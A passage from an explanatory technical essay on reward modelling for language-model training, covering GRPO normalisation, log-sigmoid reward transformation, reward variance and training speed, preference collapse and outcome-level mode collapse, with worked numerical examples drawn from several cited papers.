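Narrowing the range of rewards doesn't help with GRPO, which restores the range by dividing by the standard deviation. This division also discards much of the information that collapse would have destroyed. Even if an accurate reward model gave four similar stories almost equal rewards, such as 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89, their advantages would be 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. GRPO would give these small differences as much weight as those between a right and a wrong answer.

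These examples assume that the rewards for new responses have the same shape as the rewards in the training lists. But a group drawn from the policy may contain four good stories or four bad ones, so the shape of its rewards depends on the policy as well as the utility function.

### Reshaping rewards after training

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and transform its output before training the policy. Any increasing function of the reward preserves the order, so the question is which function to use. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive one from a definition of the goal. They want the policy to write the responses that the starting model would write, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, such a policy satisfies

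$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,P(\text{good} \mid y).$$

With an exponent of $1/\beta$ on the last factor to control its strength, this matches the optimum under a KL penalty if the transformed reward is $u = \log P(\text{good} \mid y)$. It remains to define "good". Wang and colleagues call a response good if a labeller would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the transformed reward is then

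$$u(y) = \log\sigma\big(r(y) - r_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Below the reference reward, $u$ rises almost as fast as $r$. Above it, $u$ soon levels off at zero. If one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, the raw rewards raise the odds of the second over the first by a factor of 10 at $\beta = 1$, while the transformed rewards raise them by a factor of only 1.01. People would hardly notice the difference between two such responses, and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

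For four responses with rewards between 0 and 4, the log-sigmoid optimum is about $(4, 2.8, 1.2, 0)$. If the responses are equally likely under the starting model, training on these raw rewards with $\beta = 1$ gives them probabilities of 0.72, 0.22, 0.04 and 0.01. Transforming the rewards with the second response as the reference, and using $\beta = 0.5$, gives probabilities of 0.68, 0.29, 0.03 and 0.004 at almost the same KL divergence from the starting model. The transformation brings the top two probabilities closer together and makes the worst response rarer.

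Wang and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained reward models with 220 million parameters and used them to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2. For helpfulness, the reference was the starting model's 85th-percentile reward on each prompt, estimated from 64 sampled responses. For harmlessness, it was the reward for a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". They trained policies with several penalty weights and compared them at equal KL divergence from the starting model.

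Policies trained on the transformed rewards had higher win rates at every KL level, as judged by both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2. Training on raw rewards had made policies more likely to format answers as lists and to tell users to consult a professional, and the transformed rewards reduced both tendencies. The policies' rewards also became more concentrated, with fewer very low and very high scores. The reward model and its ordering of responses to each prompt were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that the distances between rewards matter in practice.

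Both parts of the transformation were necessary. Subtracting the reference reward alone made no difference, as the formula for $\pi^*$ predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero made the results worse, because Bradley-Terry rewards are defined only up to an additive constant for each prompt.

The transformation also changes how two reward models combine. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw rewards add up to the same total. If the two judgements are independent, the transformed rewards add up to the logarithm of the probability that a response is good in both respects, and this probability is 1.8 times as high for the first, more balanced response. Because the transformation can change the ranking of responses, it can also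 change which one best-of-$n$ sampling picks. Wang and colleagues found that it improved results there too, with up to 191 samples per prompt.

This transformation can't undo reward collapse. If two prompts have the same list of rewards and the reference has the same rank in both, the transformed lists are identical. The transformation also can't recover preference strengths that the reward model never learned.

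A developer could also implement a version of the prompt-aware proposal by training one reward model with a utility that separates all the responses, then applying a different transformation to the rewards for each type of prompt. For factual questions, a steep step at 0.5 would turn $(1, 0.68, 0.32, 0)$ into roughly $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, while stories would keep their graded rewards. The developer could adjust the step without retraining the reward model, and could place it higher for questions where most answers are wrong. The reward model has to separate the responses first, because no transformation can separate two responses that training has tied.

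### Reward variance and training speed

The gaps between rewards also affect how fast the policy learns. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the variance of the rewards over responses drawn from the policy. This variance equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently drawn responses. A reward model can order every pair correctly with gaps of only a millionth, so high accuracy does not guarantee high variance.

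Under their first theorem, raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes training time at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance under the starting policy. This holds for both the learned reward and the true one. Earlier work had shown that a low variance makes the gradient small, but a small gradient could in principle grow quickly. Razin and colleagues proved that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient stays small for a long time.

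A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly compared with training on a model that misranks almost every pair of responses. The inaccurate model still has to give high rewards to some truly good responses that the policy already writes fairly often. The proof assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, and both theorems assume exact gradients, which real training only estimates from samples.

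Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. In some cases, a policy did better when trained on a learned reward than on the true reward, because the learned reward had a higher variance. Razin and colleagues normalised the rewards because multiplying every reward by 10 raises the variance by a factor of 100 without separating the responses any better.

Evenly spread rewards vary less than polarised ones, but the difference is too small to matter much for training. For long lists, their variance is a third as large, which raises the lower limit on training time by a factor of $3^{1/3} \approx 1.44$. For lists of four, the factor is 1.21. The variance would have to be a thousand times lower to raise the limit tenfold.

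The policy also affects reward variance more than the utility does. If the policy already answers a factual question correctly 99% of the time, rewarding correct answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0 gives a variance of only 0.0099, far below the $1/12$ for stories whose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Razin and colleagues similarly show that the same reward model can produce high variance for one policy and low variance for another.

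By this measure, reward collapse might speed up training, because it spreads the rewards for even nearly equal stories over the whole range. The policy would then learn quickly from differences that labellers barely noticed. But high variance in the rewards is useful only if large gaps correspond to real differences in quality.

### Preference collapse

Song and colleagues suspect that reward collapse partly causes mode collapse, in which a language model keeps giving similar responses. Two later explanations for the loss of variety don't involve the reward model's training.

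Xiao and colleagues, whose authors include Weijie Su from the reward collapse paper, start from the same formula for $\pi^*$. Suppose a perfect reward model gives response A a probability $p$ of beating response B, and the starting model writes A in a share $q$ of the cases in which it writes one of the two. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy's share for A is

$$\frac{qp}{qp + (1-q)(1-p)}.$$

The trained policy's probability of writing A equals $p$, the share of labellers who prefer A, only if $q$, the starting model's probability of writing A, is one half. If 60% of labellers prefer A but the starting model writes it only 10% of the time, the trained policy writes it 14% of the time. If $q$ is 1%, the trained policy writes A 1.5% of the time. Preference collapse is the limiting case in which $q$ approaches 0 or 1 and the labellers' preferences have almost no effect.

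A smaller penalty weight can cause preference collapse by itself. Even with an unbiased starting model, $\beta = 0.1$ turns a 70% preference into a probability above 99%. Xiao and colleagues add that if the reward model is imperfect, for instance because of reward collapse, adjusting $\beta$ may improve its calibration. Because this adjustment rescales the rewards equally on every prompt, it could correct rewards that are too far apart on all prompts but couldn't restore the differences between prompts.

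To remove the bias, they replace the KL penalty with a bonus of $-\log\pi(y)$, whose average is the policy's entropy. The optimal policy is then proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, which matches the labellers' preferences whatever the starting model was. They also prove that this is the only regulariser that does so, up to terms that don't affect the optimum.

In practice the bonus produced unnatural text, because most strings of words are nonsense and the reward model has never learned to score them. For OPT-1.3B, a small open language model, perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is) rose from about 7 to 2,344. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only to responses with a high enough probability under the starting model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

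Xiao and colleagues measured how far each policy's preferences between two sampled responses differed from the reward model's. The new method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. However, a policy that matches preferences better is not necessarily more varied. The new method produced lower entropy than the ordinary KL penalty in all 18 settings tested. With Llama-2-7B at $\beta = 1$, for example, entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, while the average response more than doubled in length.

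They stopped the reward model's training early, so reward collapse is unlikely to have caused the mismatch. Their evidence for preference collapse is that the starting model's share $q$ was close to 0 or 1 for most pairs of sampled responses. This is weaker evidence of lost opinions than it may seem, because a response's probability shrinks with every added word. A short text can be thousands of times as likely as a long one that expresses the same view.

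### Outcome-level mode collapse

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the practice of maximising expected reward. They consider a policy that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and its reward exceeds the policy's average by $a_i$, then under exact gradient training

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

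The probabilities on the right-hand side give an advantage to outcomes that are already common. Suppose two stories have a reward of 1 and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and everything else has a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the two terms are 0.15 and 0.10, and the first story's lead grows even though both stories have the same reward.

As the policy stops choosing bad outcomes, its average reward approaches 1 and the advantage of both stories approaches zero, which slows the growth of the ratio. In this example the ratio still grows without limit, but eventually only in proportion to the square root of training time, rather than exponentially as Sinha and colleagues conclude. With a KL penalty, the formula for $\pi^*$ shows that two equally rewarded stories keep their original ratio at the optimum. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable even with this penalty,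 but their proof leaves it out.

Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained Google's open language model Gemma-3 4B on puzzles with several valid solutions and measured what share of them it found. A program checked each answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0, so there was no learned reward model to collapse. All the methods used a KL penalty. The model trained with ordinary GRPO found 16% of the solutions to puzzles about cause and effect, 32% for three-dimensional reconstruction and 10% for logical expressions. Polarised rewards and a KL penalty evidently don't guarantee that a model will find varied solutions.

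Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by how often the outcome appears in the sampled group. It raised the three shares to 44%, 90% and 61%. The share for the first puzzle type depends on tuning, and ranged from 18% to 44% across 15 combinations of group size and scaling limit.

In theory, the scaled method makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. For the two lists of four, the probabilities would be $(0.5, 0.5, 0, 0)$ with polarised rewards and $(0.5, 0.34, 0.16, 0)$ with evenly spread ones. Two draws would differ 50% of the time in the first case and 61% in the second. If the policy were trained this way, Song and colleagues would be right that even spacing encourages diverse responses.

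The method is hard to apply to stories, however, because it has to count how often each outcome occurs, and two sampled stories are almost never identical. Every story in a group of 16 would have the same frequency, so the scaling would multiply all the rewards by the same number, and GRPO's normalisation would remove the effect. A developer would first have to decide which stories count as the same outcome, for example by grouping them by plot.
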